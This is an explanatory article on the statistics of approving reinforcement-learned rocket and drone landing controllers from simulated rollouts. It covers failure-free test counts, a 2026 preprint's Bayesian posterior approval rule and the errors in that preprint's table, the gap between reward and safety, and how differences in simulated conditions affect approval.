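# Approving Learned Landing Controllers from Simulation Trials

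## What a simulated landing record can and cannot show

A landing controller is the software that steers a vehicle through the final part of flight to touchdown. Many times a second, it receives measurements of the vehicle's position and motion and sends commands to the engines or control surfaces. In conventional landing software, engineers write the rules that turn measurements into commands. A *learned controller* gets its rules from training, in which a computer repeatedly simulates the landing and adjusts a neural network according to how the attempts went. The engineers then freeze the network, so that it no longer changes, and test it.

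Most testing of learned landing controllers is done in simulation. It yields a record such as "96,656 safe landings in 100,000", and somebody must decide whether that record is good enough to put the controller into a real vehicle. The decision depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely the simulated landings resemble real ones.

### How training produces a controller

In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) trained a controller for a simulated rocket that begins its descent far to one side of the pad. The controller receives 29 numbers, including altitude, velocity, tilt, remaining fuel and distance from the pad, and the simulation adds sensor noise to many of them. It receives no wind data, so it can respond to wind only after the wind affects the rocket. Twenty times a second,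 it sends one of 18 possible commands, each of which sets thrust on or off, pitch in either direction or neither, and roll in either direction or neither.

Other learned controllers observe fewer quantities or control more of the vehicle. The controller in *WaveLander* (2026) lands a drone on a platform rocking in the waves. It observes four quantities (height, tilt, and how fast each is changing) and commands only the vertical speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2018) presents a controller trained to set the thrust of every engine on a planetary lander directly from the lander's estimated state.

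All three teams used reinforcement learning. After each command the simulator returns a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the network to raise the total reward over a whole landing. Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket gains a little reward for every bit of distance it closes and loses a little for time, thrust, and going too fast to brake in the distance left. A good touchdown adds as much as 55 points, and a failed one subtracts between 15 and 51. Training ran for 16 million decisions.

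They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a controller in small steps by limiting how much any single update can gain from changing the probabilities of its commands. *Inverted Landing in a Small Aerial Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used soft actor-critic (SAC) for upside-down drone landings. SAC maximises reward together with entropy, a measure of how varied the controller's choices are.

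Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* that a controller with a higher average reward than another can have a lower chance of landing safely. Reward adds up over the whole descent, so a controller can collect plenty of it on a smooth approach and then hit the ground too hard.

### Rollouts, pass rates and targets

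To decide whether to approve a controller, testers count its safe landings in simulation. A *rollout* is one complete simulated landing attempt under randomly drawn conditions. The simulator scores each rollout as safe or unsafe against a list of touchdown limits. Jiang and Yang count a rollout as safe only if it meets their limits on position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle, and both landing legs touch the ground.

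The list of conditions for a successful landing can decide whether a controller is approved. Chowdhury and Joshi require only that the rocket land on the pad, slowly enough and without too much sideways speed. They do not require it to be upright, and one landing they counted as successful had a tilt of 50.71° at touchdown. They state that their 96.656% success rate is not an upright-landing rate, and they give no figure for a stricter rule with a 10° tilt limit. However, about 5% of their successful landings tilted by more than 10.149°, so the rate under the stricter rule could be at most about 91.8%. Anyone who required a 95% success rate would accept this controller under the first rule and reject it under the second, based on the same rollouts.

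If $S$ of $n$ rollouts end in safe landings, the *pass rate* is $\hat{p} = S/n$. It estimates the *success probability* $p$, which nobody observes directly. This is the true chance that the controller lands safely under stated operating conditions. The *safety target* $p_0$ is the minimum success probability required for approval.

Who sets the target depends on the vehicle. A developer can often decide alone to fly its own research drone over an empty test field. A customer, such as a space agency buying a lander, decides whether the product meets the contract. The range safety office at a launch site can forbid a flight that endangers people nearby, and an aviation regulator has to approve an airliner's landing equipment. No such authority set the target that Jiang and Yang used. They chose 0.95 as a representative value, which allows one unsafe landing in twenty and is lenient for anything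 with people on board.

### How many landings without a failure

Jiang and Yang compare a controller that lands safely in 10 rollouts out of 10 with one that does so in 200 out of 200 to show that a pass rate leaves out how much evidence is behind it. Both controllers score 100%. But a mediocre controller that lands safely nine times in ten has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of completing 10 rollouts without a failure, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance ($0.9^{200}$) of completing 200. The shorter record therefore hardly counts against the possibility that the controller is mediocre, while the longer one all but rules it out.

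The same reasoning gives the number of failure-free rollouts needed to support a target. Let $d$ be the error chance that the approver will tolerate, that is, the chance of passing a controller that falls short. If the success probability is below $p_0$, the chance of $n$ safe landings in a row is below $p_0^n$. It is enough, then, to choose $n$ so that

$$p_0^{\,n} \le d.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln p_0 \le \ln d$. Since $\ln p_0$ is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

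$$n \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln p_0}.$$

For a target of 0.95 and an error chance of 0.05 (the usual "95% confidence"), the right-hand side is $-2.996/-0.0513$, or 58.4, so the controller needs 59 safe landings and no failures.

| Safety target | Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free rollouts at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
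| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

*Physical AI*, a survey of learned robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Twenty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and fifty with one as high as 5.8%. Ten successes in 10 trials support a success probability of only 0.74, and 200 in 200 support 0.985. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about half as many trials again, while each tenfold cut in the tolerated failure rate takes ten times as many.

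The last row of the table matters because rules for automatic airliner landings set limits of about one in a million. A simulator can run three million rollouts. Chowdhury and Joshi's successful landings lasted 26 seconds on average, so three million of them would take about two and a half years if run one after another. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) ran 1,024 copies of its simulator in parallel, which would cut that to under a day even at real-time speed. No flight-test programme could do the same with real vehicles.

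The formula holds only if the rollouts are independent and the tester fixes their number beforehand, and these conditions are easy to break in practice. It also allows no failures. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 rollouts instead of 59 for the same target and confidence. The test can also reject good controllers. One with a success probability of 0.99, well above the target, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 rollouts.

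Testing many candidates also weakens the guarantee. Training produces a series of saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, and a developer might test them all and keep whichever passes. Suppose there are twelve checkpoints, each with a success rate just below 0.95, and the developer tests each on its own 59 rollouts. Each checkpoint has nearly a 5% chance of succeeding in all 59, and the chance that at least one does is about 45%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of rollouts would restore the guarantee.

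The value $d$ is the probability that a controller just short of the target passes the test, not the probability that an approved controller is bad. Calculating the latter also requires a prior, which describes how plausible bad controllers were before the test. Jiang and Yang use a prior to compute a posterior approval probability, which is the probability, given the rollouts and the prior, that the controller's success probability meets the target.

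### Too few trials, or the wrong ones

A record can mislead an approver by being too short, or by coming from conditions unlike those the vehicle will meet. Write $p_{\text{sim}}$ for the controller's success probability in the simulator and $p_{\text{use}}$ for its success probability in service. The error in reading the pass rate as a forecast then splits in two:

$$\hat{p} - p_{\text{use}} = (\hat{p} - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{use}}).$$

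The first bracket is the *sampling gap*, which shrinks with more simulation. The typical size of the error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a hundred times as many rollouts make it ten times smaller. For a controller that passes 96.7% of the time, the error is 1.8 percentage points after 100 rollouts and 0.06 after 100,000. Chowdhury and Joshi's 100,000 rollouts give a 95% interval of 96.543% to 96.766%, and the controller in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) landed successfully from 97.39% of a million simulated starting states. The sampling gap is very small in records of this size. It is still large in real flight, where trials are slow and crashes cost money. The learned drone controller in *Ask to Land* (2026) made 10 real landings for each type of platform, and even ten successes in ten trials would only support a success rate of at least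 0.74, as worked out above.

The second bracket, the *conditions gap*, does not depend on $n$. Running ten times as many rollouts will estimate $p_{\text{sim}}$ more precisely but will not change the difference between $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{use}}$.

Part of this gap comes from how the simulator weights operating conditions. A success probability is an average over those conditions, and the simulator's designer decides how often each one occurs. Chowdhury and Joshi's simulator draws calm weather 15% of the time and otherwise picks a severity uniformly between zero and a maximum. Their controller landed safely in 98.84% of calm rollouts, 88.07% of those in the worst fifth of the severity range, and 68.10% of those in the strongest winds. About 17% of the rollouts came from that worst fifth. Based on their counts, if rougher weather at a landing site raised that share to a third, the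 same controller's overall pass rate would drop below 95%.

An approver who knows the local weather can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only for conditions the simulator contains. Chowdhury and Joshi state that they did not calibrate their disturbance ranges on flight data and that their model of the rocket's motion is simplified. In their simulator, the delay between a command and its execution is zero, one or two frames of a sixtieth of a second each. The pass rate was 97.76% with no delay and 88.27% with two frames, though the drop is not all due to delay, since long delays tend to come with bad weather in this simulator. If a real engine valve took four frames to respond, reweighting the 100,000 rollouts could not show how the controller would perform, because none of them includes a delay that long.

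Testers can add longer delays to the simulator, and Jiang and Yang suggest widening the tested conditions step by step. This is worth doing, but testers need measurements of the real vehicle to know that they should widen the range of delays, and by how much. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that their failure-free bounds do not establish robustness to a shift in conditions.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a way to include such measurements in the statistics, for robot arms rather than landers. They run a small number of real trials, recreate each one in simulation, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences. Adding that average to the pass rate from a large batch of simulations corrects the simulator's bias, and the final interval is wider when the correction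 rests on fewer real trials. The method needed only 20–25% fewer real trials than hardware testing alone to reach similarly tight bounds, and no fewer when the simulator differed too much from reality.

Real trials also miss some conditions, because they test a controller only in those that occur on the trial days. *WaveLander* describes a representative outdoor test in a wind of about 10 knots with gusts to 18, over waves just under a metre high, and leaves large-scale trials in other sea states to future work.

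## The 2026 landing study: approval by posterior probability

Jiang and Yang, two independent researchers, posted their landing study as a preprint in May 2026. It addresses the sampling gap between the observed pass rate and the controller's success probability in the simulator. Under their rule, testers approve the controller only if its posterior approval probability is at least 0.95, rather than comparing the pass rate directly with the safety target.

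The idea comes from the authors' earlier work on factory production. A manufacturer typically measures 20 to 50 parts and estimates a capability index, which is the distance from the average part to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. The manufacturer approves the process if the estimate reaches a fixed value, often 1.33. In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved that in large samples, a process whose true capability equals the required value passes about half the time. Measuring more parts reduces the spread of the estimates, but about half still fall below the required value. Likewise, a landing controller with a success probability of exactly 0.95 would be approved about half the time if testers approved every pass rate above 0.95.

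### The simulated lander and its touchdown limits

The lander moves in two dimensions, so it can drift sideways, descend and pitch, but it cannot roll or yaw. Each rollout starts from a randomly varied altitude, speed and pitch angle. The simulator also varies how the actuators respond and adds sensor noise and outside disturbances. A rollout ends when the lander touches down safely, crashes or becomes unstable, or runs out of time.

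Jiang and Yang score the outcome as a single number, $Y$. A rollout gets $Y = 1$ only if all of these hold at touchdown:

$$|x| \le 0.20, \quad |v_y| \le 0.15, \quad |v_x| \le 0.15, \quad |\theta| \le 0.10, \quad \text{both legs in contact.}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the target point, $v_y$ and $v_x$ are the vertical and horizontal speeds, and $\theta$ is the pitch angle. Any other outcome gets $Y = 0$.

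A landing must meet all five conditions at once, which is stricter than meeting any one of them. A controller that meets each condition 99% of the time could have a success probability as low as 95% if its violations never coincide. The score also doesn't reflect how badly a landing failed, so a lander that touches down slightly too fast gets the same zero as one that crashes.

The limits have no units, which makes it hard to judge how strict they are. For example, the simulator in the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a widely used practice problem for reinforcement learning, scales horizontal and vertical speed differently, so a limit of 0.15 on both would allow 0.75 units per second sideways and about 1.1 downwards. Jiang and Yang do not say that they used this simulator, but an engineer would need the same kind of conversion to compare their limits with what a real landing leg can withstand.

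### From rollouts to an approval probability

Jiang and Yang start from the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing.

Suppose the controller then makes $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings in $n = S + F$ independent rollouts. If its success probability is $p$, the chance of that particular sequence is $p^S(1-p)^F$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. With a uniform prior, the result is

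$$f(p \mid S, F) = \frac{(n+1)!}{S!\,F!}\; p^S (1-p)^F,$$

which statisticians call the Beta$(1+S,\,1+F)$ distribution. Its mean is $(S+1)/(n+2)$, and it narrows as rollouts accumulate.

The *posterior approval probability* $q$ is the share of this distribution that lies at or above the safety target $p_0$:

$$q = P(p \ge p_0 \mid S, F) = \int_{p_0}^{1} f(p \mid S, F)\, dp.$$

Jiang and Yang call the remainder, $1-q$, the posterior false-approval risk. It is the probability, given the same rollouts and prior, that the success probability is below the target.

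A computer evaluates the integral at once, but there is also a way to do it by hand. If someone draws $n+1$ random numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and sorts them, the one in position $S+1$ follows exactly the Beta$(1+S,\,1+F)$ distribution. That number falls below $p_0$ when at most $F$ of the draws land above $p_0$. Each draw does so with probability $1-p_0$, which gives

$$1 - q = \sum_{k=0}^{F} \binom{n+1}{k} (1-p_0)^k\, p_0^{\,n+1-k}.$$

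When there are no unsafe landings, only the first term remains and $1-q = p_0^{\,n+1}$. With a target of 0.95, the controller that scores 100% over 10 rollouts has $q = 0.43$, and the one that scores 100% over 200 rollouts has $q = 0.99997$.

### When the rule approves, rejects or continues

Jiang and Yang recalculate $q$ after every rollout. They approve the controller if $q \ge 0.95$, reject it if $q \le 0.05$, and otherwise run another rollout. They allow no decision before the 30th rollout and stop at the 100th even if $q$ is still between the two thresholds. Only rollouts made after the network is frozen count, because those from training could make the controller look better than it is. Jiang and Yang describe 30 and 100 as settings for their experiment, not as proposed certification requirements.

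Without the 30-rollout minimum, a controller would qualify for rejection before any test, because the uniform prior puts only 5% of the probability above 0.95, so $q$ starts at 0.05. A failure on the first rollout would lower $q$ to 0.0025. After 30 rollouts, four unsafe landings are enough for rejection ($q = 0.018$), but three are not ($q = 0.067$). Even 30 safe landings out of 30 give a $q$ of only 0.80, so no controller can be approved at that point.

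By this formula, $q$ first reaches 0.95 at the 58th rollout if there are no failures, one rollout earlier than the 59 required by the calculation without a prior. One failure delays approval to the 92nd rollout. Two failures would delay it to the 123rd, beyond the limit of 100, so a controller can be approved only if it has at most one unsafe landing.

The same arithmetic applies to trials with real vehicles. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* includes 51 landings of a real drone on a moving platform. Even if a single controller had made all 51 landings safely under the same conditions, $q$ would have been 0.93, and Jiang and Yang's rule would have required more landings.

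Their choice of 0.95 for the approval threshold implies a judgement about costs. In an earlier manufacturing paper, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026), they treated approval as a decision in which one kind of mistake can cost more than the other. Let $L_A$ be the cost of approving a controller that falls short and $L_R$ the cost of rejecting one that meets the target. If the tester must decide immediately, approval has the lower expected cost when $(1-q)L_A \le q\,L_R$, or

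$$q \ge \frac{L_A}{L_A + L_R}.$$

A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right if a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. That ratio may be reasonable for a research drone. For a vehicle carrying people, the ratio would be far larger, so the threshold should be higher. The landing study does not specify how bad each error is, and it leaves false rejection to later work.

### Results for twelve checkpoints

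Jiang and Yang saved ten checkpoints from PPO training, one after each million simulation steps, and only two from SAC training, because the SAC controller was already landing almost perfectly after about two million steps. In the table, "PPO-10M" means the PPO checkpoint after 10 million steps. The pass-rate rule approves any controller whose reported success rate is above 95%. The last column, reconstructed from the formula above, gives the number of safe landings in 100 that produces the reported $q$.

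| Checkpoint | Reported success | Pass-rate rule | Reported $q$ | Posterior rule | Rollouts used | Safe landings in 100 that give this $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | Reject | 0.0000 | Reject | 30 | 85 or fewer |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | Reject | 0.0123 | Reject | 32 | 90 |
| PPO-3M | 82.1% | Reject | 0.0000 | Reject | 30 | 85 or fewer |
| PPO-4M | 78.9% | Reject | 0.0000 | Reject | 30 | 85 or fewer |
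| PPO-5M | 79.4% | Reject | 0.0000 | Reject | 30 | 85 or fewer |
| PPO-6M | 88.6% | Reject | 0.0046 | Reject | 31 | 89 |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | Reject | 0.2415 | Continue | 100 | 94 |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | Reject | 0.0005 | Reject | 30 | 87 |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | Reject | 0.0046 | Reject | 31 | 89 |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | Approve | 0.5729 | Continue | 100 | 96 |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | Reject | 0.0016 | Reject | 30 | 88 |
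| SAC-2M | 99.0% | Approve | 0.9645 | Approve | 74 | 99 |

For SAC-2M, 99 safe landings and one unsafe landing leave two terms in the sum:

$$1-q = 0.95^{101} + 101 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{100} = 0.0056 + 0.0299 = 0.0355,$$

so $q = 0.9645$. PPO-10M's value comes from 96 safe landings and four unsafe ones, which add three more terms:

$$1-q = 0.0056 + 0.0299 + 0.0787 + 0.1367 + 0.1762 = 0.4271,$$

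so $q = 0.5729$. Two further failures add 0.1799 and 0.1515, which brings $1-q$ to 0.7585 and gives PPO-7M's value of 0.2415.

All twelve reported values match the success rate rounded to a whole number of landings in 100. However, 100 rollouts cannot produce a rate such as 95.7%, and the SAC-2M trial stopped at 74 rollouts, which is neither of the two points at which the rule allows approval.

PPO-10M and SAC-2M would both pass a simple check against the 95% target, and their safe-landing rates differ by only about three percentage points. With 96 safe landings in 100, the posterior mean is 0.951 and the standard deviation is 0.021, so much of the distribution lies below 0.95. With 99 safe landings, the mean is 0.980 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so little of the distribution lies below the target. After 100 rollouts, a controller is approved if it has 99 or 100 safe landings and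 rejected if it has 91 or fewer. With 92 to 98, it is neither approved nor rejected.

PPO-10M is the only checkpoint that the pass-rate rule approves and the posterior rule does not. Its true success probability is unknown, so this disagreement doesn't show that approving it would be a mistake. Its $q$ is 0.573, so the controller is slightly more likely than not to meet the target. The posterior rule is more lenient for PPO-7M, requiring more rollouts where the pass-rate rule rejects it.

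More rollouts would probably settle both cases. If PPO-10M kept landing safely 96% of the time, $q$ would reach 0.95 after roughly 1,300 rollouts, which is a small number for a simplified simulator. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that a higher limit could change the outcome for controllers near the target. They check after each rollout to reduce the amount of simulation. The twelve tests used 548 rollouts, 54% fewer than the 1,200 needed for a fixed 100 per test. Most of the reduction came from the nine rejected checkpoints, which took about 30 rollouts each.

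The uniform prior has little influence on these results. Before testing, it gives a trained controller only a 5% chance of meeting the target, which may be too pessimistic for a controller its developers already think is good. A more optimistic prior, Beta(19,1), has a mean of 0.95 and raises that chance to 62%. With this prior, 96 safe landings in 100 give $q = 0.72$ instead of 0.57, and 98 give 0.94 instead of 0.89. Using it with the counts in the table would change none of the twelve decisions.

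### Why a higher reward can mean fewer safe landings

Jiang and Yang also argue that reward is a poor basis for approval. The controller with the highest average reward may not be the safest, even though all the terms in their training reward relate to safety. The reward favours a smooth trajectory, a level attitude and a completed landing, and penalises crashes and unstable manoeuvres.

That doesn't follow, because the average mixes how often a controller lands safely with how much it earns each time. If $R_{\text{safe}}$ and $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ are its average rewards in safe and unsafe rollouts, then

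$$\text{average reward} = p\,R_{\text{safe}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

A quick, economical controller might land safely 90% of the time and earn 280 points when it does, while a slower one lands safely 98% of the time and earns 240. If both earn 20 points in an unsafe rollout, the quick controller averages 254 points and the slower one 236, so a developer choosing by reward would pick the controller that fails five times as often.

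The reward in *Lunar Lander* could produce such a result. A lander that comes to rest gets 100 points whether or not it is on the pad. It gains points for being close to the pad, but loses 0.3 for every frame in which the main engine fires. If moving across to the pad takes 200 frames of main-engine thrust, the lander loses 60 points, and the controller scores higher by landing beside the pad unless being closer gains at least that much. An attempt that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution even if the lander misses the pad.

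Jiang and Yang's evidence that a high reward does not guarantee safety is stronger for individual landings than for whole controllers. They plot each rollout's reward alongside its safety result, and some unsafe landings earned comparatively high rewards. The study's tables do not list the average rewards of checkpoints, which are needed to show that a controller with a higher average reward can be less safe. Jiang and Yang report that reward generally rose during PPO training. Over the same period, the success rate fell from 89.8% after two million steps to 78.9% after four million, and from 94.1% after seven million to 87.2% after eight million. If reward kept rising during those intervals, the later checkpoints would be examples of less safe controllers with higher rewards, but reward may have fallen too. If each rate rests on about 100 landings, the larger drop is only about twice its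 standard error, so chance could explain part of it.

They also point out that approval probability improved much later in training than reward did. This is weak evidence about whether reward and safety conflict. With 100 rollouts, $q$ stays below 0.05 unless at least 92 landings are safe. If a controller's success rate rose steadily from 41%, its $q$ would stay near zero for most of training and then rise suddenly, even if its reward followed its success rate perfectly.

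Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights in *Lunar Lander*'s reward. The practitioners knew the priority was to touch down on the pad, and could see how many points their weights gave recorded landings. The researchers then trained controllers on each person's final reward and tested them in 125 rollouts.

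Five of the practitioners worked with those scores alone, and their controllers reached the pad in 20% of rollouts on average. The other six also saw a measure of how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of landings, and their controllers averaged 63%. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points. Because success rates must lie between 0 and 100%, those figures are only possible if one person's reward produced landings on the pad nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. The sample is tiny, and the participants could not train a controller to check their choices, as a developer normally would. Still, four specialists who knew the goal wrote rewards that a learning algorithm could optimize without landing on the pad.

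Tasks other than landing show a similar trade-off. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares training methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with safety constraints. Methods that earned more reward than the paper's own method typically had a substantially lower probability of staying safe. The comparison is between algorithms, so it does not show how reward and safety change as a single controller trains.

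Developers can look for these problems before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends checking that the reward ranks two trajectories the same way people do whenever people agree on which is better. It also advises separating the reward for the real goal from any extra reward added to help the controller learn, and reporting both totals. Jiang and Yang do not use reward in the approval decision.

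### Success under which conditions?

The success probability in the formulas is an average over the *operating-condition distribution*, the assumed frequencies of the conditions from which the simulator draws its rollouts. If $s(c)$ is the chance of a safe landing under conditions $c$, and $D$ is the distribution of those conditions, then

$$p_D = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[\,s(c)\,].$$

The rocket controller that Chowdhury and Joshi trained passed more than 95% of rollouts in calm weather and fewer than 95% in the worst weather. They ran thousands of rollouts in each weather group, so with a target of 0.95, $q$ would be almost 1 for a site that is always calm and almost 0 for one that always has severe weather. In their exploratory analysis, average wind speed was the measured factor most strongly associated with success. Two teams could therefore test the same controller and reach opposite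 decisions because they assumed different winds. For this reason, Chowdhury and Joshi warn against comparing the headline success rates of landing studies without accounting for their starting conditions, touchdown rules and test conditions.

Jiang and Yang used the same distribution for all twelve checkpoints, which makes the comparison fair. They caution that a controller's approval probability may not hold in a different environment or under disturbances not included in the test. A controller can also perform well on average but poorly in one condition, so the rules for automatic airliner landings set a separate limit for cases where one condition is at its worst value.

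The approval probability also does not account for doubt about whether $D$ is right. SAC-2M passed with $q = 0.9645$, which assumes that the simulated conditions match those in service. Suppose an approver thinks there is a 2% chance that they differ enough to bring the controller below its target. The probability that it meets the target in service is then about $0.98 \times 0.9645 = 0.945$, just under the threshold for approval. More rollouts could raise the 0.9645 almost to 1 but would not change the 0.98.

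### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Jiang and Yang describe their lander as a low-fidelity model for studying the approval method, without the aerodynamics or flight-control systems of a certified aircraft. They do not claim that SAC-2M, or any of their other controllers, is fit to fly, and they say the method provides neither worst-case verification nor a certification guarantee. The preprint lists data and code availability as "not applicable", so anyone repeating the twelve tests would have to rebuild the simulator.

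Their mathematics also assumes that rollouts are independent, and simulators can break that assumption by accident. Before version 3, *Lunar Lander* did not reset its wind pattern at the start of each rollout. The developers added the reset to make consecutive rollouts statistically independent. Correlated rollouts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a tester ran 100 rollouts in ten batches of ten, and outcomes within a batch had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth only about 36 independent rollouts. Even 36 safe landings in a row give only $q = 0.85$, but the formula would count all 100 rollouts as independent.

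Jiang and Yang also did not test whether their approval probabilities are calibrated. A calibration study would apply the rule many times to simulated controllers with known success probabilities, then count how many of the approved ones fell below the target. They call this important future work.

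## How often the study's rule approves good and bad controllers

Jiang and Yang left open how often their rule would approve a controller that falls short of the target. For their settings, this can be answered without simulation because the rule can approve a controller only at the 58th rollout, if every landing has been safe, or at the 92nd, if exactly one has been unsafe.

### Approval chances at different success probabilities

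A controller with success probability $p$ completes 58 safe landings in a row with probability $p^{58}$. To gain approval at the 92nd rollout instead, it must have its one unsafe landing somewhere in the first 58, since otherwise the rule would already have approved it. That leaves 58 places for the failure, and each has probability $(1-p)p^{91}$, so

$$P(\text{approve}) = p^{58} + 58\,(1-p)\,p^{91}.$$

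Starting at the 30th rollout, the rule rejects a controller if its unsafe landings reach 4 by rollout 39, 5 by rollout 52, 6 by 66, 7 by 80, 8 by 94 or 9 by 100. The table below adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of landings that lead to each decision. These figures are not in the preprint, but they follow from its stated settings if rollouts are assumed to be independent. The last column is for the simpler pass-rate rule, which approves a controller with at least 96 safe landings in 100.

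| True success probability | Posterior rule approves | Posterior rule rejects | No decision after 100 | Pass-rate rule approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3% | 83% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.93 | 2% | 49% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 22% | 71% | 44% |
| 0.96 | 15% | 11% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 49% | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 0.1% | 21% | 99.7% |

*Rounding means that some rows do not add to exactly 100%.*

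The posterior rule is much better at keeping out controllers just below the target, but it also fails to approve many good ones. A controller that fails once in fifty landings, well within the allowance of one in twenty, has only an even chance of approval, though the rule hardly ever rejects it outright.

Most of this difference comes from the required pass rate. A rule that required at least 99 safe landings in 100 would approve 4% of controllers with a 0.95 probability of landing safely, 40% of those at 0.98 and 74% of those at 0.99, close to the posterior rule's approval rates. Any rule needs more rollouts to reliably distinguish 0.95 from 0.98. A single test of 500 rollouts that allowed up to 16 unsafe landings would approve under 5% of controllers at 0.95 and about 97% of those at 0.98.

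The 44% in the last column reflects the same effect that Jiang and Yang found in factory approvals, where a controller exactly at the target has about a 50% chance of passing. It is below 50% here only because exactly 95 safe landings in 100 do not exceed the 95% mark. They also proved that the range of controllers whose approval depends heavily on chance narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 rollouts, a controller within about 2.2 percentage points of the target has between a one-in-six and a five-in-six chance of passing. With 10,000 rollouts, that range shrinks to 0.22 points either side. In their later factory paper, Jiang and Yang showed that raising the pass mark by 1.645 standard errors cuts the chance of approving a controller exactly at the target from 50% to about 5%.

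The share of approved controllers that are bad depends on which controllers are tested. Suppose their success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes. Then 4.9% of the approved controllers would fall short of the 0.95 target, just within the rule's intended limit of 5%. Hardly any of the bad controllers in that population are close to the target, so they are easy to reject. Now suppose that nine in ten candidates have a success probability of 0.94 and the tenth has 0.98. The rule approves 4% of the first kind and 49% of the second, so 42% of the approved controllers fall short, far more than the intended 5%. Each is only slightly below the target, which may matter less than the percentage suggests.

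### Figures in the preprint that do not fit

The published settings cannot have produced SAC-2M's approval at rollout 74, because even with a single unsafe landing, $q$ would have been only 0.894 by then.

The values of $q$ for the rejected checkpoints do not match their stopping points either. PPO-6M stopped at rollout 31 and PPO-2M at rollout 32. Each must have had exactly four unsafe landings by then, because an earlier fourth would have ended the test at rollout 30 or 31. Four unsafe landings give $q = 0.020$ at rollout 31 and 0.023 at rollout 32, but Jiang and Yang report 0.0046 and 0.0123, the values for 89 and 90 safe landings in 100. Perhaps they ran all 100 rollouts for every checkpoint and worked out the stopping points separately, but they do not say so in the preprint.

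Success rates such as 95.7% must come from a different number of rollouts. If PPO-10M landed safely in 957 of 1,000 rollouts, for example, its $q$ would be about 0.83 rather than 0.573. It would still fall short of approval, but by much less.

These problems do not change the main decisions. The stated rule would still approve a controller with 99 safe landings in 100, at rollout 58 or 92 depending on when the failure came. Replacing 74 with either number changes the total of 548 rollouts by less than 20. However, readers cannot reproduce the table as printed, and they would need the code to find out why.

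### One landing apart from the classical test

Statisticians had a standard way to approve something from a count of successes long before this study. They calculate a lower confidence bound on the success probability and approve if the bound reaches the target. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value $p_L$ at which a record as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of only 5%:

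$$\sum_{k=S}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

The bound reaches 0.95 when a controller at exactly 0.95 would have at most a 5% chance of producing $F$ or fewer unsafe landings in $n$ rollouts. Jiang and Yang's condition, $1-q \le 0.05$, uses the same sum with $n+1$ rollouts in place of $n$:

$$\text{classical: } P(\text{at most } F \text{ failures in } n) \le 0.05, \qquad \text{posterior: } P(\text{at most } F \text{ failures in } n+1) \le 0.05.$$

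The posterior rule gives the same answer as the classical one would if the controller had made one more safe landing. With no failures, the posterior rule needs 58 landings and the classical test needs 59. With one failure, they need 92 and 93. Thulin's formula for the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), shows the same relation, since it is the uniform-prior bound with one success removed from the data. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that the classical bound is also a Bayesian bound, under the lopsided prior Beta(0,1).

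The two methods also nearly agree on the study's own controllers. For 96 safe landings in 100, the classical probability is 0.436 and $1-q$ is 0.427. For 99 in 100, they are 0.037 and 0.036. The classical lower bounds are 0.911 and 0.953, so a tester using only the classical method would hold back the first controller and approve the second.

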